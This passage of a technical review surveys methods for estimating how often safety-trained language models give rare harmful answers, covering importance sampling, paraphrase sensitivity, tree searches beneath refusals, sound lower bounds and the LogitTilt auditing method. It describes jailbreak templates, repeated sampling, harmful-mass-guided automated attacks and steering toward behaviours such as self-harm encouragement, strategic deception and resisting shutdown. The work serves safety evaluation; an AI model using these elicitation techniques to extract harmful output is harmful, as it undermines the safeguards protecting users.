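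A divergence-bounded test can use the estimate of p that Angell and colleagues' method produces, but the method does not set a divergence budget for an adversary. The KL divergence it minimises does not involve the original model. The ideal proposal needs the fewest samples even though it is far from the original model, which is at distance zero and needs the most. Needing few samples therefore doesn't show how hard the model is to attack.

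### What 10,000 samples per query showed

Before making any estimates, Angell and colleagues sampled responses by brute force. They gave five open models with safety training 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak added. StrongREJECT's judge, a small fine-tuned language model, scores each response at one of five levels from 0 to 1, and the team counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. The first column below comes from a single "greedy" response, in which the software always picks the most likely token.

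| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The columns differ in how the software picks tokens as well as in the number of responses, so the comparison isn't exact. But for every model, the number of queries with a harmful answer kept rising as samples accumulated. The ranking also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes but less safe after 1,000 samples per query.

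The right-hand column gives only a rough estimate of each harm probability p. One harmful answer in 10,000 samples gives a 95% confidence interval for p of about 0.0000025 to 0.00056. An estimate this rough is still useful for a divergence test, because the worst case under KL(Q‖P) changes only slowly with p.

### How accurate the estimates are

For most queries, estimates from 1,000 proposal samples agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and say they can estimate probabilities around 0.0001 from 500 samples. They got similar results for sycophancy and hallucination on two of the models, where the advantage was largest for the rarer behaviour. The saving in computation is smaller, because the tester must also search for a proposal and score each sample under the original model.

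The check is weakest for queries that very rarely produce harmful answers, where the method is most needed. The comparison leaves out every query for which brute-force sampling found no harmful answers. When p is near 0.0001, brute force yields an average of only one harmful answer per 10,000 samples, so the reference value is very unreliable. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², too low to confirm with any practical amount of brute-force sampling.

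Xun and colleagues built a harder test. They drew a billion short responses from a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 50 million for each of 20 ordinary prompts, and searched them for behaviours that a text pattern can detect, such as profanity or a stray Chinese character. This gave them 21 tasks with probabilities between about 0.00001 and 0.1, along with genuine samples from the ideal proposal for each. No method both used little compute and came close to the ideal. Steering reached the required hit rate of 10% on only 12 of the tasks. On one profanity task, its output was largely gibberish and its divergence reached the scoring cap of 50 nats.

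They then used the samplers to estimate probabilities from 960 draws. Of the 4,968 samplers that met the hit-rate requirement, 1,394 were close enough to the ideal for 960 draws to suffice by the e^KL rule, and their median estimate was about 7% too low. Most of the others gave underestimates, which were worse the further the sampler was from the ideal. The best prompt-based methods were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90.

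These results don't carry over directly to refusals, because researchers have a well-studied steering direction for refusing but nothing comparable for mentioning goblins, one of the behaviours on which steering always failed. Mixing and switching also reduced the divergence of every sampler that Xun and colleagues tried them on, which supports that part of the design. But an importance-sampling estimate can be too low, which is a concern for safety testing. It misses any harmful answer that the proposal never produces, so it can't put an upper limit on p the way 300 straight refusals can.

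The effect of underestimating p depends on which divergence is limited. If the true p is 0.0001 and the estimate is 20 times too low, the calculated worst case at 1 nat of KL(Q‖P) falls from 15.5% to 11.0%. Under a limit on maximum divergence, the worst case is proportional to p, so it would also be 20 times too low.

### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues next asked how much p depends on wording. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request, without instructing it to make them more effective as attacks. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests, leaving 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. Paraphrasing often changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm probability was 0.00000013 with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst paraphrase.

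The worst of 25 noisy estimates will tend to look worse than it is, and the lowest estimates are the ones most likely to be too low. Both errors exaggerate the gap. However, Angell and colleagues also checked the effect by ordinary sampling, with 100 responses per wording on 100 of the requests:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Same requests, worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
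| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

So the effect is real, whatever its exact size.

A budget calibrated on one wording can fail badly on a paraphrase. For the request about prejudice, a tester who measures a harm probability of p = 0.00000013 will calculate that a budget of 0.1 nats keeps the worst case below 1%. For the worst paraphrase, the harm probability is 28% with no perturbation, and 0.1 nats could raise it to 49%. If the judge would label the same responses harmful under both wordings, the paraphrase must have moved the output distribution by at least 3.8 nats. Even if the first estimate was 100 times too low, the minimum would be 2.6 nats.

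An ordinary change of phrasing can thus exceed many times over the budget that seemed generous for the original prompt. The calculation was correct for that prompt, but a rephrased prompt has a different output distribution.

A tester could instead define the original distribution over wordings and responses together, by picking a paraphrase at random and then sampling a response to it. The harm probability is then an average over wordings. If only one of 26 wordings is dangerous, with a 28% chance of a harmful response, the average is about 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the probability for the original wording. Averaging obscures the most dangerous wording, as it does when a divergence is averaged over prompts, so the tester also needs to calculate the harm probability separately for the worst wording found.

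### Forecasting the worst unseen query

No list of paraphrases is complete. Angell and colleagues therefore ask how likely it is that at least one of n new queries has a harm probability above some threshold τ. If the new queries are independent draws from the same source as the evaluated ones, the answer is

P(at least one query above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of queries with a harm probability of τ or less. If one query in 1,000 is above the threshold, the chance of meeting at least one among 1,000 new queries is 63%.

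They estimated F from 30% of the paraphrases and found that the forecasts matched the remaining 70% well. The framework comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, but they take F directly from the data instead of using the theory's limiting distributions. The formula therefore can't forecast values above the highest one in the evaluation set. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluated queries exceeds τ, it gives zero for any n. The limiting distributions allow extrapolation, and Jones and colleagues used them in 2025 to forecast rare behaviours. But they had no practical way to measure p for each query, so they substituted the probability of a particular handwritten answer. Combining the two approaches is an obvious next step.

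The test of the forecast was also fairly easy. A random split of the paraphrases puts versions of nearly every request on both sides, so the result shows that the method can make predictions for new wordings of familiar requests. It leaves open whether the method can do so for new requests or for users who are actively trying to break the model.

### Other ways to estimate rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the opposite case, where the model always outputs its most likely token and the inputs are random. They estimated how often random inputs make a small transformer output a given token, for true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model and compared its estimates with reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling over inputs was the most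 accurate, but it fails when it can't find an input that triggers the behaviour. Their alternative, activation extrapolation, needs no such input because it fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values or output scores and extrapolates into the tail. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

Sampling more than once also matters to people who only want to find a jailbreak. Angell and colleagues cite Beyer and colleagues (2026), who show that attacks become more successful and more efficient when the attacker draws several responses per attempt. A prompt with a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer on each draw has a 65% chance of producing at least one in ten draws. An attack success rate based on single responses will undercount such prompts. This rate also differs from p for a fixed prompt, because the attacker is changing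 the wording too.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample from tilted distributions. They repeatedly cut a completion at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result so that high-scoring text becomes more common. They then combine samples from several strengths of tilt to reconstruct the tail of the original distribution. They tested this on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, looking for text that is hard to read. The most extreme completions were a few syllables repeated dozens of times, which the readability formula wrongly rates as very hard to read. The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the behaviour, which a yes-or-no judge doesn't provide.

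Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which Liu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, also needs such a score. The multilevel method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains. An event with a probability of one in a million becomes six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The "twisted" part comes from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), in which a trained auxiliary function guides generation towards the desired kind of text while the response is still incomplete. According to Xun and colleagues, Liu and colleagues train that function in stages on responses with higher and higher classifier scores. Guided generation can still fail in the same way as the poor proposal. In a test reported in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling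 for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), the original twisted method hit the target event in 87% of samples, but its estimates were spread over a range several times wider than the true probability of 0.00009.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, make the proposal by changing the model's weights, so they don't need harmful examples to start from. Their training penalises divergence from the original model at each token and adjusts the penalty when the importance weights become unstable. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion. In their easiest setting, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷. In their tests, the method of Dorman and colleagues found no events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. Yang, Mittal and colleagues chose events that a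 program can verify, such as the presence of a given token, because they wanted reliable reference values. Angell and colleagues study harmful answers, which are a more relevant target but have to be identified by a judge, which is a less rigorous check.

### When the judge is wrong once in a thousand

Angell and colleagues name judge error as a limitation. It can easily dominate the result when the true harm probability p is near 0.0001. If the judge catches every harmful response but wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured harm probability is p + (1 − p)f. A judge with f = 0.001 correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless responses, yet it would raise a true value of 0.0001 to a measured 0.0011, and ten out of every eleven flagged responses would be harmless. To keep false alarms below about a tenth of the true value, f would have to be under 0.00001, and confirming that would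 take some 300,000 harmless responses with no false alarms. Missed harmful answers distort the estimate less, since a judge that catches only half of them halves it.

False alarms could also explain the repeated-sampling results, though the data on Olmo-3-7B make this unlikely as a general explanation. If f were 0.0001, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have at least one of 10,000 responses flagged for 63% of queries. Only 17.9% of Olmo's queries had any flagged response, so if the judge errs at the same rate on every model, f can be at most about 0.00002. False alarms would then account for no more than 17.9% of queries on any model, well short of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. This argument fails if the judge wrongly flags Llama's harmless responses more often than Olmo's, which is possible because some of Llama's may discuss the subject before declining. An f of 0.00002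 would inflate a true p of 0.0001 by a fifth and a true p of one in a million by a factor of about 20.

Importance sampling can magnify the effect of a false alarm. Harmful answers have tiny weights, but an ordinary refusal is more common under the original model than under the unsafe one, so its weight is above 1 (2 in the small example). One wrongly flagged refusal in 1,000 draws from the good proposal would add 0.002 to the estimate, making it about 21 times too high. The same mistake in 10,000 ordinary samples would add 0.0001 and only double the estimate. A tester should therefore read the flagged responses with the largest weights before relying on the estimate, because there are usually few of them and they determine most of it.

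### Closed models and long responses

The method also requires access to the model's weights, both to steer it and to calculate how likely each response was, so outsiders can't run it on a closed model. Some alternatives need less access. Dorman and colleagues' basic procedure uses only completions, although the interface must let a tester continue a partly written response. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) works through intermediate levels of severity to estimate how often a distribution of prompts leads to bad behaviour, rather than p for one prompt.

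All the experiments by Angell and colleagues use single-turn requests and models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Their formulas for extending the method to reasoning models and conversations are valid, but could require too many samples to be practical, because divergence adds up over tokens. A proposal that differs from the ideal by 0.01 nats per token is 5 nats away over a 500-token response, which requires about 150 draws. Over 5,000 tokens of reasoning it is 50 nats away, and the number of draws has 22 digits. Xun and colleagues saw the problem at a smaller scale when they allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens and used a language model as the judge. Every method did worse than on the short tasks, even though the two behaviours they tested occurred in more than one response in 5,000. Switching back to the original model early avoids many of the extra draws if the opening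 words determine whether the answer will be harmful, but with a long chain of reasoning, this may not be determined until thousands of tokens later.

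## Counting harmful continuations beneath a refusal

Importance sampling estimates a model's harm probability from random draws. A tester can also use the token probabilities to list the most likely responses, then add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, call their version of this method "bounded continuation analysis". They apply it to models whose greedy response to a harmful request, formed by choosing the most likely token at each step, is a refusal.

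### Generation as a tree

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Text generation is a Markov chain if the state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Each possible next token leads to a new prefix, with the probability the model assigns to that token. The prefixes form a tree that starts at the prompt, and each complete path from the prompt is one possible response.

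The harm probability within L tokens is then

H_L = Σ P(y₁ … y_L | x), summed over all continuations y₁ … y_L that the judge labels harmful

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ branches after eight tokens, which is too many to add up. Kapoor and colleagues prune the tree with a rule from LLMChecker, a tool that Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) introduced in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. At each prefix, the rule keeps the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α, up to a maximum of k tokens. The probability of all other tokens goes to an end state labelled "unknown".

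Gross and colleagues used such trees to check short continuations for gendered wording, sentiment and copied text. One of their largest trees, covering five tokens generated by Mistral-7B, had 260,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. Kapoor and colleagues made the method faster by processing all prefixes of the same length together, and they used a language model to judge whether each finished branch was harmful. They set α to 0.99, k to 2 and L to 8. A tree of that size has at most 256 finished branches and needs at most 255 next-token calculations.

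### A two-token example

Suppose α is 0.9, k is 2 and L is 2. A model starts its response to a harmful request with "I" with probability 0.80 and "Sure" with probability 0.15. Together these pass the threshold, so the rule discards all other tokens, which have a combined probability of 0.05. After "I", the next token is "cannot" with probability 0.92 and "can" with probability 0.05. "Cannot" passes the threshold alone, so the rule discards every other token, including "can". After "Sure", the two most likely tokens are "here" (0.60) and "but" (0.20). They cover only 0.80, but the rule keeps no more tokens because the cap is two.

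| Branch | Calculation | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I cannot | 0.80 × 0.92 | 0.736 | Safe |
| Sure here | 0.15 × 0.60 | 0.090 | Harmful |
| Sure but | 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.030 | Safe |
| All discarded branches | 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.144 | Unknown |

The harmful mass is 0.090, although greedy decoding gives "I cannot". Kapoor and colleagues' algorithm gets the same number by working backwards from the leaves. Harmful leaves have the value 1 and safe leaves have the value 0. The value of each earlier prefix is the sum of its retained branches' values, weighted by their probabilities. "Sure" therefore has the value 0.60, "I" has 0, and the prompt has 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.090. If the judge's labels are right, the true probability of harm within two tokens is between 0.090 and 0.234, depending on how much of the unknown mass is harmful.

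The example is worrying for two reasons. The judge labelled "Sure here" harmful before the model had written anything harmful. The rule also discarded "I can" because the refusal beside it was so likely, even though "I can" could well lead to a harmful answer.

### What the bound limits

"Bounded" in the method's name refers to how much of the original distribution the tester searches. Kapoor and colleagues don't rescale the retained probabilities, so every number in the tree still comes from the original model. They never construct an altered distribution Q, and no step limits a divergence. Like importance sampling, the method only estimates p.

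If sampling software returned only the three retained branches in the example and scaled their probabilities up to sum to one, it would be using an altered distribution, 0.16 nats from the original.

If the tokens retained at every prefix carry at least the threshold share α of the probability, the finished branches carry at least α^L of the total after L tokens. For α = 0.99 and eight tokens, that is 92%. The guarantee weakens quickly with length. A threshold of 0.95 guarantees only about 36% over 20 tokens, and even 0.99 guarantees only 13% over 200. Keeping 90% of the probability over 200 tokens would take a threshold of about 0.9995 and an enormous tree.

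The guarantee fails if the cap k cuts off a list before it reaches α. When k = 2 and the two most likely tokens have 90% of the probability at every prefix, only 43% of the mass remains after eight steps, however high α is. Gross and colleagues found that the Gemma models needed three tokens on average to reach 90% on 153 ordinary prompts.

Refusals are more predictable than ordinary text, but probably not predictable enough for the cap to be harmless. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) searched similar trees for harmful requests and found an average of about 2.33 candidate tokens per step for Llama-3.1-8B, even with default sampling settings that discard roughly the least likely tenth of the probability. A cap of two must therefore exclude some candidates at some prefixes.

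A tester can see how much coverage the cap costs by reading the unknown mass off the tree. Kapoor and colleagues don't report it.

### Four models that all refuse

Kapoor and colleagues tested four open models on the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public test set. For each behaviour, they gave each model the plain request, then the same request inside each of 18 jailbreak templates of familiar types, such as role-play and fictional framing.

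The paper defines generative-attack susceptibility as the largest harmful mass among the prompts an attacker tries within a given number of queries. With no queries, it is the harmful mass for the plain request, and it can only rise as the attacker tries more prompts. The paper gives one figure per model without explaining how it combines the 100 behaviours, though an average is the natural reading.

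| Model | Harmful greedy responses, plain request | Harmful mass, plain request | Harmful mass, worst template | Behaviours with any harmful sample under the templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

On plain requests, Mistral's harmful mass is about 50 times that of the Qwen models and 100 times that of Llama, even though the four models look identical under greedy decoding. A divergence budget narrows the relative gap but doesn't close it. If the scores were the harm probabilities for a single prompt, an ideal adversary with a budget of 0.1 nats could raise the probability of harm to about 41% on Mistral and 4.6% on Llama.

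The templates raise the two Qwen models' scores from 0.004 to about 0.91, above Mistral's, while Llama's remains the lowest. A model's low score on the plain request is thus poor evidence of its score on the same request in another form, as Angell and colleagues also found with paraphrases.

However, pruning may partly explain the reversal between Mistral and Qwen. Harmful mass can't exceed retained mass, and a model that spreads its probability over many tokens loses more mass to the unknown state. It would therefore score lower even if every continuation were harmful. The Qwen scores imply that the trees for their worst templates kept at least 90% of the mass on average. Mistral's trees may have kept only 80%, in which case nearly all of the retained mass was harmful.

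The last column makes sampling look less informative than it is. It counts a behaviour if any response under any template was judged harmful. It presumably covers only the 30 behaviours for which Kapoor and colleagues drew samples, since 76.7% is 23 out of 30. They drew 100 responses for each of 18 templates, or 1,800 per behaviour. If one in 1,000 harmless responses were wrongly judged harmful, false alarms alone would put the figure at 83%.

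In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much such a count depends on the judge. They sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times. When they counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, 100% of the requests succeeded at least once. With a language model as the judge, 50% did. Some of the responses were incoherent or had nothing to do with the request.

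Comparing harmful mass with the average share of harmful samples would be fairer, because that share doesn't saturate in this way. For a harm probability of 0.211, 100 samples give a standard error of about four percentage points, which is easily small enough to separate Mistral from the others.

### How well the score predicts sampled responses

For each of the 540 combinations of 30 behaviours and 18 templates, Kapoor and colleagues compared the harmful mass with the share of the 100 sampled responses that a separate classifier labelled harmful. The rank correlation was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.61 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. The relationship was still positive in a regression that allowed for some behaviours and templates being easier than others.

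The score can also help a red team choose which templates to try. Picking the template with the highest harmful mass for each behaviour produced harmful samples 2.6 times as often as picking at random on Mistral, and 7.4 times as often on Qwen2.5-7B. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some templates work better than others on nearly every request. A tester who reused the best one every time might do almost as well.

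These correlations measure agreement in rank order, so they don't show that a harmful mass of 0.2 means harmful answers 20% of the time. All 540 combinations also use templates, so the correlations don't test the scores for plain requests, including the difference between 0.002 and 0.211.

A second experiment used harmful mass to guide an automated attack, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and discards the weakest candidates. Normally a judge scores the candidates by the responses they draw. Kapoor and colleagues ran the attack 120 times per model with each kind of score, replacing Qwen2.5-1.5B with a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1:

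| Model | Judge guides the search and picks the final prompt | Harmful mass guides, judge picks | Harmful mass guides and picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 58.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 64.2% | 73.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 38.3% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.8% | 62.5% | 36.7% |

Harmful mass guided the search about as well as the judge did. The largest difference was on DeepSeek, where 21 runs succeeded only with harmful mass and 10 only with the judge. Even that may be chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if the two guided equally well. Running both searches and counting a success in either raised the success rate to between 52% and 82%. But two searches will nearly always succeed more often than one, and the paper doesn't compare this with running the judge-guided search twice.

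When harmful mass was also used to pick the final prompt (last column), the success rate fell by more than half on three models and by about 40% on Mistral. The highest-scoring prompts were often not the ones that drew a fully harmful answer.

### A lower bound that is never too high

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree but require stronger evidence before counting a branch. They follow each branch for up to 128 tokens and add its probability to the total only once the judge labels the text harmful. The total is a lower bound on p because each counted branch is a separate harmful outcome. This bound holds with certainty, whereas a sampling-based interval holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

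The bound assumes that once the judge classifies a response as harmful, it will still do so whatever the model adds. Most of the experiments use a judge that searches for words on a list, which always meets this condition but also counts a response as harmful if it names a listed item only to warn against it. A judge that evaluates meaning may break the condition, because a later sentence can show that an alarming opening was part of a harmless answer. The guarantee then doesn't cover p for complete responses.

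To find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues average the network's internal values over 64 harmful example responses and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference as a harmful direction. The search favours prefixes that are likely and close to that direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful branches, so the bound is lower but still valid, and more computation can only raise it.

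The experiments tested two Llama models and Phi-4 on a handful of prompts, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens for each setting. Each experiment covered several settings and took about an hour on one H100 graphics processor. In most settings, ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses, so its lower bound was zero. The tree search usually gave a positive lower bound, but never above about 0.0000013, and often below one in a trillion.

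The bounds were extremely loose wherever they could be checked by sampling. In one test, 8.6% of sampled responses were harmful, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4% to 20.7%, and the tree search gave a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁹. In another, the rate was 10% and the bound was 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. At a budget of 0.1 nats, a tester who mistook the first bound for an estimate of p would calculate a worst case of 0.7%, when the worst case with p at 8.6% is 24%.

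The looseness comes from counting long responses one at a time. If each token of a 60-token response has a probability of 0.7, the whole response has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and even a thousand such responses have a combined probability of only about 5 × 10⁻⁷. A model can still give harmful answers 10% of the time if they are spread across an immense number of different wordings. Sampling can easily estimate that rate because it doesn't need to visit every answer.

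A lower bound on p can show that a model is unsafe, but a divergence test needs an upper bound, for which Nazeri and colleagues fall back on ordinary sampling. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, they could draw only about a dozen to a hundred responses, and when none was harmful, the upper bound was still between 4% and 28%.

### What a judge can tell from eight tokens

Kapoor and colleagues avoid the problem of tiny probabilities by stopping after eight tokens, or about six words, so their judge has to guess how the response will continue. Eight tokens is too short for a typical refusal from Llama-3.1-8B, which Lin and colleagues found averages about 23 tokens.

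Harmful content usually takes longer to appear. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 13,000 harmful responses for *From Judgment to Interference* and found the harmful words spread roughly evenly from beginning to end. The labels are approximate because the researchers marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. They then trained a monitor to stop harmful responses as early as possible. After seeing 18% of the tokens on average, it was about as accurate as a classifier that reads the whole text. Harmful responses in their data average a little over 400 words, so 18% is about 75 words.

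A judge that sees only six words can overestimate or underestimate harm. An agreeable opening may lead to vague or harmless text, in which case harmful mass overstates the danger. This would explain why harmful mass worked so badly for choosing final prompts in the attack experiment. The opposite error occurs when a model starts with a warning and then complies. Several of the harmful responses that Nazeri and colleagues found open with a disclaimer much longer than eight tokens before complying. Lin and colleagues kept apparent refusals in their search, at low priority, because such responses can still turn harmful. They also gave unfinished responses a graded score, because a yes-or-no label gives too little information about a text that may be becoming harmful.

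A short horizon can be useful because openings strongly influence what follows, and many refusals start the same way. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of the 91 greedy refusals that Qwen2.5 gave to harmful JailbreakBench prompts open with identical words. For a model like that, eight tokens are enough to recognise the usual refusal, but they are less informative about other responses. When the software sampled with high randomness, 43% of responses departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those went on to refuse in different words.

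Harmful mass at eight tokens is best read as the chance that a response opens as if the model were going to comply. Its correlations with sampled responses show that it is a useful warning sign. To estimate harm from it, a tester could have the model finish each leaf several times, judge the complete responses, and weight the results by the leaves' probabilities. This would take more computation, but it would correct the labels and keep the short tree's coverage.

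### Harm in the discarded branches

Finishing the leaves does not account for the branches that the pruning rule has already removed. The rule removes the most alternatives when a refusal is strongest. If a model gives at least 99% of the probability to one refusing token at each of the eight steps, the tree has a single branch and the measured harmful mass is zero, but the true probability of harm could be as high as 7.7%. A model that complies once in 20 responses could therefore get the same score as one that complies once in 10,000.

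For three of the four models, the possible loss is much larger than the score. If the 92% guarantee held throughout, the probability of harm within eight tokens could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7.9% for Llama and from 0.4% to 8.1% for the Qwen models, so the order of these three models on plain requests is unknown. Mistral's would still be clearly the highest, at 21.1%. But the guarantee holds only if the cap never takes effect. If the two likeliest tokens covered less than about 97% of Llama's probability at each step, enough probability would be discarded that Llama could match Mistral.

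Lin and colleagues provide some evidence that unlikely branches contain harmful answers. They search for a single harmful response whose likelihood, relative to responses of typical likelihood, exceeds a chosen threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, they found one for 12.5% of 128 harmful prompts with a strict threshold and for 31.25% with a very loose one. The strict search would have found nothing for more than half of the prompts with a known harmful response. Even the loose figure may be too low, because 70% of the searches on this model ran out of time at an intermediate threshold.

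Finding one improbable harmful response shows that a tester can't assume the discarded branches are safe, though their total harmful probability may still be small. Ordinary sampling can check this with little compute, because it draws from discarded branches as often as the model would. If 1,000 full responses contain far more harmful answers than the tree predicts, either pruning removed harmful branches or the eight-token labels marked harmful responses as safe.

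## Tilting a model's answers under a token-probability floor

Unlike a tree search, a test with a divergence budget has to change the model's probabilities. LogitTilt, the method in *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026), comes closest to doing this under a limit. It makes a chosen behaviour more likely but forbids any token whose probability under the original model falls below a floor. This floor caps the KL divergence at each token, but it is far too loose to cap the divergence of a whole response.

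### Mixing two next-token distributions

LogitTilt runs the same network twice for every token. The first run reads the conversation as it stands and gives the ordinary next-token probabilities, p. The second run also reads a hidden instruction to show the behaviour, and usually a short opening phrase, and gives a second set of probabilities, b. The software then samples the next token v from the distribution

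q(v) ∝ p(v) × b(v)^β

This formula appears in the paper as a sum of logarithms, ln p(v) + β ln b(v), which is equivalent after rescaling. The strength parameter β is zero or more. At zero the model is unchanged, and larger values favour the tokens the instruction makes likely. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a token gets a high score only if both are reasonably high.

Before sampling, LogitTilt removes every token whose original probability p(v) is below the floor τ. In this invented example, τ is 0.01 and the tokens are possible first words of a reply to a harmful request:

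| First token | Original p | With the instruction, b | q at β = 1 | q at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.807 | 0.422 |
| That | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.126 | 0.262 |
| Sure | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.067 | 0.316 |
| Yes | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| KL(q‖p), nats | | | 0.052 | 0.829 |

"Yes" is the most likely word under the instruction, but the floor removes it because the original model would use it only once in 200 replies. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to "Sure" and the divergence approaches 3.69 nats.

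### What the floor guarantees

Every token that survives has an original probability of at least τ, and q(v) can't exceed 1, so the ratio q(v)/p(v) is at most 1/τ. Averaging its logarithm over draws from q gives

KL(q‖p) ≤ ln(1/τ)

For τ = 0.01, the limit is 4.6 nats per token. Skapars and Manino set the floor at 0.0001, which allows 9.2 nats. The limit holds for any instruction and any strength unless no token reaches the floor, in which case the software picks the most likely token. With a floor of 0.0001, this can happen only when the model spreads its probability over more than 10,000 tokens.

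By the chain rule, the per-token limits add up over a response. The limit is about 2,300 nats for a 250-token reply, the longest the experiments allow, and about 6,900 for a conversation with three such replies. Only 20.7 nats are needed to make a one-in-a-billion harmful answer certain, and the limit for just three tokens is 27.6. The guarantee for a whole response therefore rules out almost nothing. The actual divergence is probably far below the limit, which assumes that every sampled token sits exactly at the floor, but Skapars and Manino don't report it.

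A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri (2026), *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggests a tighter scheme. At each token, the software would cap the ratio between the altered and original probabilities, for example at 2. The product of the caps then limits how much likelier any event can become over the whole response. A cap of 2 still allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ over 100 tokens, or 69 nats. To limit the total, the reader proposes keeping a running product and switching to the original model once it reaches a value fixed in advance. With a value of 2.718, neither the maximum divergence nor the KL divergence of the response could exceed 1 nat. This would be a divergence budget in the strict sense, although the comment includes no experiments.

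The floor also changes the output distribution by itself. If it removed 1% of the probability at every position, a 250-token reply would use 2.5 nats of the divergence budget before any tilting.

Ordinary text often contains tokens that the floor would forbid. In one setting, the least likely token in the original model's samples had a probability of about one in 5.6 million, compared with one in 7,700 under LogitTilt. When Skapars and Manino removed the floor, LogitTilt's lowest token probability fell to one in 115,000, but the amount of harmful behaviour and the average token probability hardly changed.

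### Four models and eight behaviours

LogitTilt is an add-on to Bloom, an auditing pipeline from Anthropic. In Bloom, one language model takes a description of a behaviour, works out what to look for, invents scenarios, plays the user in conversations with the target model, and scores the transcripts. The full method, WILT, combines LogitTilt with G-PAIR, in which the auditing model revises its conversational strategy using the scores from earlier attempts.

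Skapars and Manino audited four models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. They tested eight behaviours: racial bias, political bias, reinforcing a user's delusions, encouraging self-harm, dangerous medical advice, strategic deception, resisting shutdown and, as a harmless control, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. Each behaviour had 100 scenarios of three conversation turns. The baseline was best-of-n sampling, which ran Bloom eight times per scenario. LogitTilt and WILT got five runs, to keep the computation equal.

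The results for self-harm encouragement on Qwen3.5-4B were:

| Method | Behaviour presence | Mean token probability | Geometric mean | Presence, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 51.0% | 51.1% | 27.5% | 44.3% |
| G-PAIR | 66.2% | 51.4% | 27.6% | 55.4% |
| LogitTilt | 99.5% | 54.4% | 37.1% | 96.0% |
| WILT | 100.0% | 56.0% | 40.0% | 94.1% |

Behaviour presence is the judge's average rating on a ten-point scale, turned into a percentage. It measures severity, so 51.0% doesn't mean that 51% of the replies were harmful. It also describes only one selected transcript per scenario, and the judge helped select them, which favours transcripts that scored high by chance. As a check, the last column shows scores for the same transcripts from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was harsher on every method, but LogitTilt still scored highest.

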